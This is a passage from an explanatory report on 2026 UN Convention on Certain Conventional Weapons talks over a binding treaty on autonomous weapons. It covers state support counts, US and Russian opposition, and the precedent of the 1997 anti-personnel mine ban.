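Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist more cautiously describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. The campaign's worldwide count of 130 is higher than the number of parties to the CCW, so it must include countries outside the convention.

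Before the conference, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms, closer to guidelines, because international humanitarian law already governs how states fight. Russia, India and Türkiye supported that position. In November, Russia also raised procedural objections and pointed to an earlier paper in which it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

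In these accounts, both governments argued that the existing duties are enough, not that jamming makes autonomous targeting unavoidable. Those duties apply to a weapon out of contact, but they don't specify how many minutes or square kilometres a decision made before launch can cover. Supporters of a treaty say such questions need their own rules.

Løvold concludes that these supporters will now have to work outside the CCW. Governments did so for anti-personnel mines, negotiating the 1997 treaty that banned them separately after the CCW had agreed only on partial restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five European countries that border Russia have since left it, citing the threat to their security.
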